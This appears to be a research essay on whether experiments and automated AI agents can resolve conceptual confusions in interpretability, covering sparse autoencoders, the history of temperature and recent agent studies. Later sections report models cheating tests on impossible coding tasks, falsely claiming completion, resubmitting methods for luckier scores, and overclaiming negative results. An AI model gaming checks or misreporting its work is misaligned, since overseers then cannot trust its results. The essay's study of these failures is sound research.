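Experiments on small networks take little compute, and researchers can examine every part of the network. Superposition, modular addition and induction heads first became clearer in networks with only one or two layers.

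Smaller networks are not reliably easier to explain. The clearest counterexample is ARC's 432-parameter network, which remains unexplained, while the transformer that learned modular addition has been explained despite having hundreds of times as many parameters. The XOR network is smaller still, with six hidden neurons, but too many explanations of it passed the tests. Larger size can also help, since Yin and Steinhardt needed larger models to tell the roles of induction heads and function-vector heads apart.

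A different division seems to fit the record better than any of these three. Some questions are unclear because they rest on a false assumption about the network. Asking what happened at the moment of grokking assumes a sudden event, and asking which mechanism produces in-context learning assumes a single ability. Measurements gave strong evidence against both assumptions. Other questions are unclear because nobody has settled what would make an answer right. Examples include which pixels matter, which factors are the real ones, and what a feature is. Measurement can't answer these questions until somebody decides what to measure.

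Experiments sometimes clarify one part of a case and leave another stalled. Many people who worked on sparse autoencoders assumed that there was one right dictionary, and experiments gave them good reasons to doubt it but no definition of a feature. The work on toy models of superposition avoided this problem because the experimenters chose the features themselves. Anyone who devises an explanation after looking at seven cases can make it fit them, so the explanation in this section is a suggestion that future cases could easily overturn.

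### Which cases people remember

The seven cases are also not a fair sample, because people who say experiment clears up confusion tend to mention the cases where it did, and a project that left everyone as puzzled as before may never become a paper.

There is also a less obvious bias in the opposite direction. People may call a question confused only after it has gone unanswered for a while, so experiment gets no credit for the confusions it clears up early. Some researchers suspected that grokking was peculiar to transformers, and examples from other networks refuted this so quickly that the question now looks like a simple gap in knowledge. If it had stayed open for ten years, someone would probably have said that the field didn't know what it meant by grokking.

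These biases could be large. Suppose experiments cleared up 20 of 100 unclear questions, or 20%. If people remember 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, they remember 16 of each, and experiment seems to work half the time. If they instead remember everything, but 15 of the successes came so quickly that nobody counts those questions as confusions, experiment seems to have cleared up 5 of 85, or about 6%.

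Nobody knows how many questions experiment has clarified or how many have stalled, so counting known successes and failures gives little evidence about the odds for the next question. How the clarification happened in each case is better evidence, but the cases are not independent. Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because of the toy models of superposition, and Neel Nanda worked on modular addition, other mathematical groups and sparse autoencoders. Habits that helped or hurt in one case could easily have carried over to another.

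### How thermometers improved the idea of temperature

Newell and the microprocessor study are discouraging about experiments without good concepts. The history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature*, is more encouraging. NYU lecture slides on the book quote the astronomer Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that every thermometer maker had his own standard.

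Even thermometers with the same fixed points disagreed. According to NYU, if mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and the water thermometer about 26 when the mercury thermometer reads 50. Nobody could check which was right against the real temperature, because measuring it requires a thermometer.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed known amounts of hot and cold water. On his scale of 80 degrees, an equal mixture of freezing and boiling water should be at 40, and his mercury thermometer read 38.6. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which may not be true, as a comment on *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* points out.

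Chang answers that scientists can start from an imperfect system and use its results to improve it, which he calls epistemic iteration. In an example NYU gives, Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel's temperature affected the result. The vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what he was trying to measure. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the two fluids' temperatures, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the experiment.

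Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 40°, the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity, and it starts at 50°. The first result is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 50 = 41°. If the vessel then starts each trial at the previous result, the next two results are 40.1° and 40.01°. The error shrinks tenfold each time, even though the experimenter doesn't know the right answer.

Concepts can improve in a similar way. People first judged warmth by touch. They then came to trust thermoscopes, which show whether something is getting warmer but don't give a number, because these mostly agreed with touch. They could then use thermoscopes to correct touch, as when the same water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Chang calls this self-correction. He distinguishes it from enrichment, where a later stage refines an earlier one without contradicting it, as when thermometers added numbers.

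The failed Othello probes, which led researchers to a better description of the board, are an example of self-correction in interpretability.

In the 19th century, Henri Victor Regnault used one of the best tests of thermometers: he required those of the same type to agree with one another, which he could check without knowing the true temperature. Paulo and Belrose in effect applied the same test to sparse autoencoders when they changed only the seed. Iteration doesn't always converge, and on this test larger dictionaries agreed less.

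Chang measures progress by improvement in qualities such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, because nobody can directly check how close a theory is to the truth. These qualities mostly improved together for temperature, but they can conflict for features, as when a larger dictionary reconstructs activations better but merges "blue" and "square" into one latent.

Some concepts may also be impossible to standardise as temperature was. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* compares Chang's account with research on quality of life and argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, can't be standardised. People reasonably disagree about what makes a life go well. If the meaning of "feature" depends on what a researcher wants to do with a network, it may be closer to quality of life in this respect, though nobody has shown that it is.

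### A field in crisis, or without a paradigm

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability had its basic concepts from the beginning. People who call the field "pre-paradigmatic" suggest that it still lacks them. In Thomas Kuhn's account, a new science starts without agreement on theories or facts. Researchers then settle on a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, and use it to solve puzzles. Results that don't fit (anomalies) pile up until they cause a crisis, in which researchers question basic assumptions and turn to philosophy. Eventually most of them adopt a new paradigm that deals with the anomalies better.

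According to Sharkey, interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. It took from them the idea that networks represent things, and that representations can be spread over many units and added together. It also took many of their methods. Looking for the inputs that most excite a neuron goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments in 1959, and neuroscientists had long been burning or cooling parts of brains to see what changed.

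Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. The first began in about 2012 and ran into trouble over polysemantic neurons. Neuroscientists had known of similar neurons since perhaps 1998 and called the property "mixed selectivity". The second wave began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition and soon adopted sparse dictionaries, which also had a history in neuroscience. By 2025 it had its own anomalies: latents that split and absorb one another, features that take up several dimensions without clear boundaries, and no good explanation of representations that span several layers. Sharkey thinks many of the conceptual problems arise because "feature" has no satisfactory definition. In his view, a crisis had begun by the time Google DeepMind published its disappointing results on detecting harmful intent.

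If this history is right, experiments made polysemantic neurons impossible to ignore, but computational neuroscience already had many of the ideas for dealing with them. Interpretability may not be able to borrow ideas this way again, as Sharkey himself thinks it has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of relevant ones.

He tentatively proposes that some of the next ideas could come from parameter decomposition, which his team has worked on. It writes all of a network's weights, θ, as a sum:

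θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The method looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Each should also correspond to one mechanism, such as the one that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing that component shouldn't change the output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant. A feature is then a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

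Someone can always add more latents to a dictionary, but components must sum to the network's actual weights, which limits how finely a researcher can split up the network. Sharkey stresses that these advantages are theoretical and that the methods he described were not yet robust or scalable enough to confirm them. The definition also leaves researchers to decide how to measure simplicity and how to weigh it against the number of components.

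In a reply to the post, Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in some of Sharkey's paragraphs and found that they made nearly the same case for the existing approach. He suspects that people who say "pre-paradigmatic" just mean that the field has no good paradigm. He also doubts that the inherited framework is the right one, since language models have been easy to experiment on for several years and it hasn't got people very far. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, if not "pre-paradigmatic".

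Sharkey concedes much of this. He says he never called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, although he expects it to reduce confusion about words such as "feature". He accepts that interpretability may count as pre-paradigmatic if people see it as a branch of machine learning rather than neuroscience, and he isn't sure the label should affect what anyone does.

Kuhn's scheme is useful here mostly for its account of anomalies, in which ordinary experiments are important even when they resolve nothing. But the scheme is loose enough to fit many histories. Kuhn doesn't specify how many anomalies make a crisis, and some researchers are still making progress with sparse dictionaries.

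### A distinction that needed no experiment

Chang's examples all involve instruments, but people can sometimes clear up part of a confusion by noticing that a word has two meanings. Iwan Williams did this for the word "feature" in 2024, using the philosophers' distinction between vehicle (what carries the information) and content (what the information is about).

Williams and colleagues explain how distinguishing the contents of representations from their vehicles, the parts of the network that carry those contents, turns the vague question of which features a model has into two more manageable ones. The first is what the model represents. For example, does a language model represent causes in the real world, or only how words tend to occur together? Does it represent properties of the user? The second is what the vehicles are. Are they single neurons or directions, and how do vehicles for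 objects and properties combine into a vehicle for a whole fact?

Absorption is easier to describe in terms of content and vehicle. The content "starts with S" is clear, but no single latent is its vehicle, because a different latent represents it on the word "short".

Drawing the distinction between a vehicle and its content took no experiments, and more activation data wouldn't have produced it. The distinction doesn't settle which vehicles a network has or what gives a vehicle its content. If a direction is active on pictures of cats, for example, we still have to explain what makes it represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. Some philosophers appeal to the inputs that activate a vehicle, others to how the system uses it, and others to a match in structure between the vehicles and the world.

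Such theories can affect which experiments people trust. Williams and colleagues describe how Harding turned some of them into practical tests and argued that a method for erasing a property from a model's activations can't distinguish the intended property from others that could be confused with it. A distinction can also change how people interpret an existing result. In experiments at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey altered a model's internal states and tested whether the model could report the change. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald distinguished noticing that something has changed from knowing what has changed, and concluded that Lindsey's results established only that the model could notice a change.

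Williams and colleagues also have philosophical reasons to doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and they illustrate the point with the life sciences. A biologist can study an organ, its cells or the molecules inside them, and a neuron that counts as a simple part at one level has a mechanism of its own at the next. Which level matters most depends on what the biologist wants to explain, and none is the real one. Similarly, "blue" and "blue square" might both be good features. But if one decomposition of a network turned out to be the best for predicting, explaining and controlling it, there would be little reason to keep the others. Finding out whether one is best would take experiments.

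## Whether automated research would resolve the confusions

AI systems may soon run far more of these experiments than people can. In the older cases, more experiments of the same kind rarely cleared up a confusion, but AI systems might also develop new kinds of experiment and better concepts. People would then have to judge whether the new concepts were any good.

### Rewarding methods that work

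The best case for optimism doesn't require a definition of a feature. It counts any method that looks inside a network as interpretability, provided the method does better than studying the network's behaviour alone. One researcher described in 2025 how developers could train AI agents to invent such methods:

1. An agent develops a method for analysing networks, using a set of practice tasks.
2. A program applies the method to a target network once and saves the results, which could be a dictionary of directions or something nobody has thought of yet.
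3. A second agent attempts new tasks about the network, with and without the saved results.
4. The first agent receives a reward that depends on how much the results helped.

For instance, the second agent might have to estimate how well the network could do some job if it received the best possible prompt. Finding the true answer takes a long search, but researchers have to do the search only once and can then test any number of methods against it. In simplified form, the reward for a task is

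reward = gain in accuracy + λ × share of computation saved

where λ sets the value of saving computation. The first agent never sees the new tasks, so a probe that works on a single practice task won't help much. It has to find something about the network that is useful for many purposes. If treating "blue square" as one unit makes the network easier to predict, a method that does so earns more, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether "blue square" is a feature.

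The scheme might even produce evidence on whether a network has one true decomposition. If the same units performed best on many different sets of tasks, researchers would have good reason to regard them as the network's own. Finding that different units performed best on each set would support the view that the right decomposition depends on the purpose.

But people still have to choose the tasks and λ. Suppose one method raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and saves no computation, while another halves the computation and leaves accuracy unchanged. If λ is 0.1, the first method earns the higher reward, 0.10 against 0.05. Raising λ to 0.3 reverses the ranking, because the second method's reward rises to 0.15 while the first's stays at 0.10. The researcher behind the scheme acknowledged that the reward might need precise tuning, which could take too many resources to do by trial and error.

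The same researcher gave a 15% chance that methods based only on behaviour would win on every task. The researcher also did not expect the scheme to work for turning a vague idea, such as power-seeking, into a precise one, because nobody can write down in advance how to measure success.

### Is the forecast on schedule?

The 2025 proposal included a forecast that gave about a two-in-three chance that automation of interpretability research would arrive between 2027 and 2030. The forecast assumed that inventing new approaches to interpretability would require AI systems that can do tasks that take people 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI systems can manage doubles every 100 to 250 days.

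Progress since then has been near the fast end of that range or beyond it. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter threshold of 80% success.

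In March 2026, METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. If time horizons doubled every four months from a starting point of 16 hours, they would have reached 40 hours in about August 2026 and would reach 1,000 hours in about March 2028.

This extrapolation is shaky. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A program can also check the results of most of those tasks but not a new approach to interpretability, so the time a person would take to develop one may be a poor guide to when an AI system could.

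### Research that is hard to check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, into three kinds according to how people judge the results. In "number go up" research, a score measures success. In normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can judge an answer only by thinking and arguing about it.

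The search for features includes all of these kinds of work. Reducing a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is a number-go-up task. Finding out why a latent for words starting with "S" misses "short" is normal science. Deciding what should count as a feature is mostly conceptual.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating it. He worries more about conceptual research, where experts often disagree indefinitely. If researchers can't agree on which human account of features is best, they will struggle to tell whether an AI system's account is better, or to train the system to improve.

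He still thinks AI systems may be able to do conceptual research. He finds current systems useful for thinking through philosophical questions, and notes that this work doesn't have to wait for experiments. Automated experiments could also help people evaluate arguments, for example by testing whether they judge better after hearing two AI systems debate. And some questions become empirical over time. Researchers can now test hypotheses about deceptive AI systems that were purely theoretical when first proposed.

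Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that on tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed, AI agents will produce convincing but wrong research, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents with the same weights and training data will also tend to make the same mistakes.

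Shared mistakes make a large body of evidence much weaker than it looks. Suppose ten papers support a claim and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if all ten papers depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. For example, thousands of agents studying features might all assume that features are directions because most of the papers they learned from do.

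Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on judging whether a new AI system is safe, where people might discover a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Mistakes about features usually do less harm, so later research has more chance to correct them. One of their own examples is moderately encouraging. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity 18 years later.

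Some reported figures are more worrying for the study of unclear questions. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. A question that rests on a false assumption is also impossible to answer as asked, and a good researcher has to say so instead of producing something that looks like an answer.

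### Agents with a score to improve

Several trials in 2026 show what research AI agents can already do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked in teams of five. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour.

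People had fixed the goal in advance by choosing three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. They couldn't do this by concentrating on the easiest benchmarks, because the geometric mean of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 is 0.

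The agents' methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers compared these methods with ideas from 28 people experienced in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the best would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score.

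The trial supports one part of the optimistic scheme. Methods carried over to new tests when agents developed them against several benchmarks, but not when they used only one. But Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault has no benchmark.

The agents also explored less widely than their numbers suggest. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power-seeking 95% did, in both cases following the dominant literature. Scores kept rising, so this did little harm here, but it could be a serious problem if the literature relies on a mistaken concept. The lack of variety may be fixable. When the researchers made two further agents propose methods that a language model judged to be novel, those methods scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In a broader test of behaviour, the novel method did much better on power-seeking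 but worse on sycophancy.

### Agents with a question but no score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model expects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model credit, plus graphics processors for experiments. People had set the question, but the agent had to choose an approach and decide what evidence would answer it.

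The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults on rented computers. Their first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the researchers' early ideas.

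They did much worse when those hypotheses failed. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches in small tests and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, rather than using its remaining 110 hours to start again. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

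People often cleared up earlier confusions at this point. For example, when the first linear probes failed on the Othello network, researchers tried different features instead of writing up a negative result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them, and some of the researchers who designed the study were already sceptical that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. But an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same faults when it repeated the detector project, although it found more realistic data. These results could go out of date quickly, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

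### Agents that study networks

Researchers have also tested agents on interpretability. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits that people had already explained, and asked it to work out what each part did. The agent could write its own prompts and overwrite activations. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

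The published explanations were a poor standard. Claude could recite the roles of the heads in at least one circuit without running any experiments, though it didn't rely only on memory, because its accuracy dropped when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results. In another case, the agent disagreed with people who had called one head a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

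An automated experiment exposed an unclear concept, the "previous-token head". Nobody had said how often a head must attend to the previous token to count as one. Testing more texts would give a more precise percentage, but it wouldn't determine how high the percentage must be.

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a test that doesn't rely on human explanations. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the predictions barely change, the heads probably do the same thing. Agents could easily run this test on thousands of pairs, but people devised it.

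Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the problem of memorised answers by using 84 small transformers with circuits that were known by design. Their agents again received the circuit and had to explain its parts. They also had to give each part one of five labels, such as "aggregator". Four models took turns as the agent:

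| Model | Correct labels | Correct descriptions of the whole task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

The stronger models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses. Their mistakes more often came in testing, through incomplete plans or faulty code. GPT-5.4 had the soundest plans but the most trouble running them. Better coding should fix some of this. But the circuits do simple things such as counting and sorting, for which people already have good concepts, so the trial is little evidence of whether agents could invent a missing concept.

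Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built agents that search for features as well as explain them. The agents write sets of prompts and look for candidate features that statistically separate the sets and have a coherent meaning. They have found features specific to certain languages or relevant to safety. But the designers had to choose these criteria, so they decided what the agents would count as a feature.

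People therefore set the goal in all three studies, and they mostly decided what would count as an answer. It is also unclear how much agents gain from looking inside networks. According to Barez and colleagues, interpretability agents get no clear advantage from current tools such as activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Agents using current tools might therefore earn very little reward in the optimistic scheme. The scheme's supporters can reply that its purpose is to find better tools.

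### If sparse autoencoder research had been a hundred times faster

If researchers in 2024 could have run experiments on SAEs a hundred times faster, their research as a whole would have sped up by much less. A ten-week project with eight weeks of experiments and two weeks of thinking would have taken about 2.1 weeks, nearly all of it spent thinking. The project would have been less than five times as fast.

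One part of the work, describing latents, has become more than a hundred times cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million latents from GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. Researchers could then afford to describe very large dictionaries of latents, but it took a control experiment by Heap and colleagues to show that latents from randomised networks often score about as well as those from trained networks.

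The known problems with SAEs would probably have fared like this:

| Problem | What it took to find it | Effect of faster experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Latents change with the random seed | repeating the same training | found almost at once |
| Larger dictionaries merge or split latents | comparing many sizes | found much sooner |
| Latents make poor probes | many data sets and a fair comparison | found much sooner |
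| Some latents have gaps | a property with known answers, and somebody who noticed the gap | probably found sooner |
| Randomised networks also have readable latents | a control that researchers had used on saliency maps in 2018 | found sooner only if somebody thought of it |
| Nobody can say whether "blue square" is a feature | a decision about what counts as one | still unresolved |

Automated researchers might do better than this on the control, because when experiments take little effort, they can run every standard control they have read about. They can also be good at finding old ideas. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher describes leaving Claude overnight to improve SAEs on artificial data with known features. The F1 score, which combines how many features an SAE detects with how often its detections are right, rose from 0.88 to 0.95. With occasional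 human help, it reached 0.97 within another day, matching probes trained on the right answers. Along the way, Claude found and adapted an algorithm from a 2010 paper that the researcher had never heard of.

But the goal was fixed here too, because whoever made the data had already decided what the features were. In the comments on the post, the researcher suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this data set, and plans to test the new SAE on others.

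Speed could also have made the confusion worse. *SynthSAEBench* identifies a type of SAE that improves its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the features. Fast agents that judged SAEs mainly by reconstruction, as people did in 2024, might well have found such designs early and counted them as progress.

Better tests would have corrected some of this, and with automated research they might also have arrived sooner. *SAEBench* (Can, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024), a broad set of tests, came out in December 2024, about seven months after Anthropic published its large dictionaries for Claude. But *SynthSAEBench* reports that tests of SAEs on language models are too noisy to tell which designs are better. A hundred times as many runs would cut random error to a tenth, which would help a lot, but would not show whether the tests measured the right thing.

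Google DeepMind's puzzle about why its latents did so badly at detecting harmful intent would probably have remained too. Retraining the SAEs a hundred times wouldn't have solved it, because the researchers needed another way to identify the concepts the model used. With faster experiments, they might have run into the puzzle in early 2024 instead of 2025, which would have given them an extra year to look for such a method.
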